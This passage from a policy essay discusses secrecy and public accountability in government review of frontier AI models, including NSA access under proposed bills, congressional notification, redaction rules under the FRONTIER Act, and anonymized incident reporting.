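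The public also received mixed messages. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" on December 2, while three agencies said in a notice the same day that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. A bank could not tell from these statements how urgently it needed to replace its encryption.

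The companies could publish cryptographic fingerprints of their findings now without revealing the weaknesses. When it became safe to release the details, anyone could check them against the fingerprints to confirm that the findings existed when the fingerprints were published and had not changed since.

### Who would check the government

VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them, and that the process resembles a "secret regulatory regime". He still considers the government's handling of the encryption problem smart. Both judgments can be right, because officials may handle one danger well and also use the same secrecy to favor a company or conceal a mistake.

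Secrecy can also favor companies that already have access to officials. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that the White House mostly left out smaller and open-source developers when it previewed its framework for reviewing models. The government has much less reason to withhold rules that apply to everyone than to withhold one company's test results.

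Some bills would give more information to an agency about which the public can learn little. The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July as S. 5061, would require developers to give the NSA access to a model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. A 1959 law lets the NSA withhold almost anything about its activities, so FOIA requests would reveal little about how the agency used that access.

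Congress can review information that is withheld from the public. Under Moran's bill, the Commerce Department would have to inform ten congressional leaders within 48 hours of a report about an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. The list includes both parties' leaders but only the chairs of the relevant committees, so the minority party's senior committee members would depend on others to tell them. The notices would describe what companies had done but not how officials had used the companies' reports.

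An inspector general could oversee how an agency handles restricted AI submissions, using a log of everyone who opened a file, why, and where they sent it. The agency could publish totals from the log without exposing any secrets. Warner's bill offers another possible source of oversight, a board that would include independent technical experts with Top Secret clearances. The board would develop tests and best practices, but Congress could also ask it to review whether officials were classifying or withholding too much.

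### Redacted public versions

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to publish a summary and a redacted copy of each verifier's assessment. They could redact trade secrets, security details and a few other kinds of information, but "only to the extent reasonably necessary". They would also have to describe and justify what they removed. The description would work somewhat like a Vaughn index, but would be available without a lawsuit.

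A company's justification for a redaction matters only if someone can reject it. Hattingh warned in 2025 that several state bills had no procedure for challenging redactions. He proposed a review in which the attorney general would hear the company's reasons and let it suggest another way to inform the public. Under the FRONTIER Act's version for assessments, federal officials and participating state attorneys general could ask the Commerce Department to review a redaction, and the department would have 30 days to decide whether it was proper. Journalists and researchers could not start a review, although Hattingh notes that federal law on hazardous chemicals allows members of the public to petition for one.

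Even a company that redacts honestly can remove important information. Hattingh gives the example of a new testing method that a competitor could copy after learning its basic premise. The company might have to redact the whole method, and readers could not then judge its quality. A licensed verifier could help by publishing its opinion of the method without describing it.

Readers of anonymous summaries may still guess which company had an incident, because so few companies train the most advanced models. Warner's bill would create a public database of AI incidents that disguised the identity of those affected, and SB 53 requires anonymized, combined reports on incidents each year. An agency could delay publication or combine several years of incidents, but either would make the summaries less useful as warnings.

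For the virus test in the earlier example, a useful public version could state that the model gave substantial help, who ran the test, whether the developer had since added safeguards, and whether an independent expert agreed. The volunteers' plans and the transcripts would stay in a confidential annex. The developer should decide what to make public before filing, because Exemption 4 will not protect anything it publishes.
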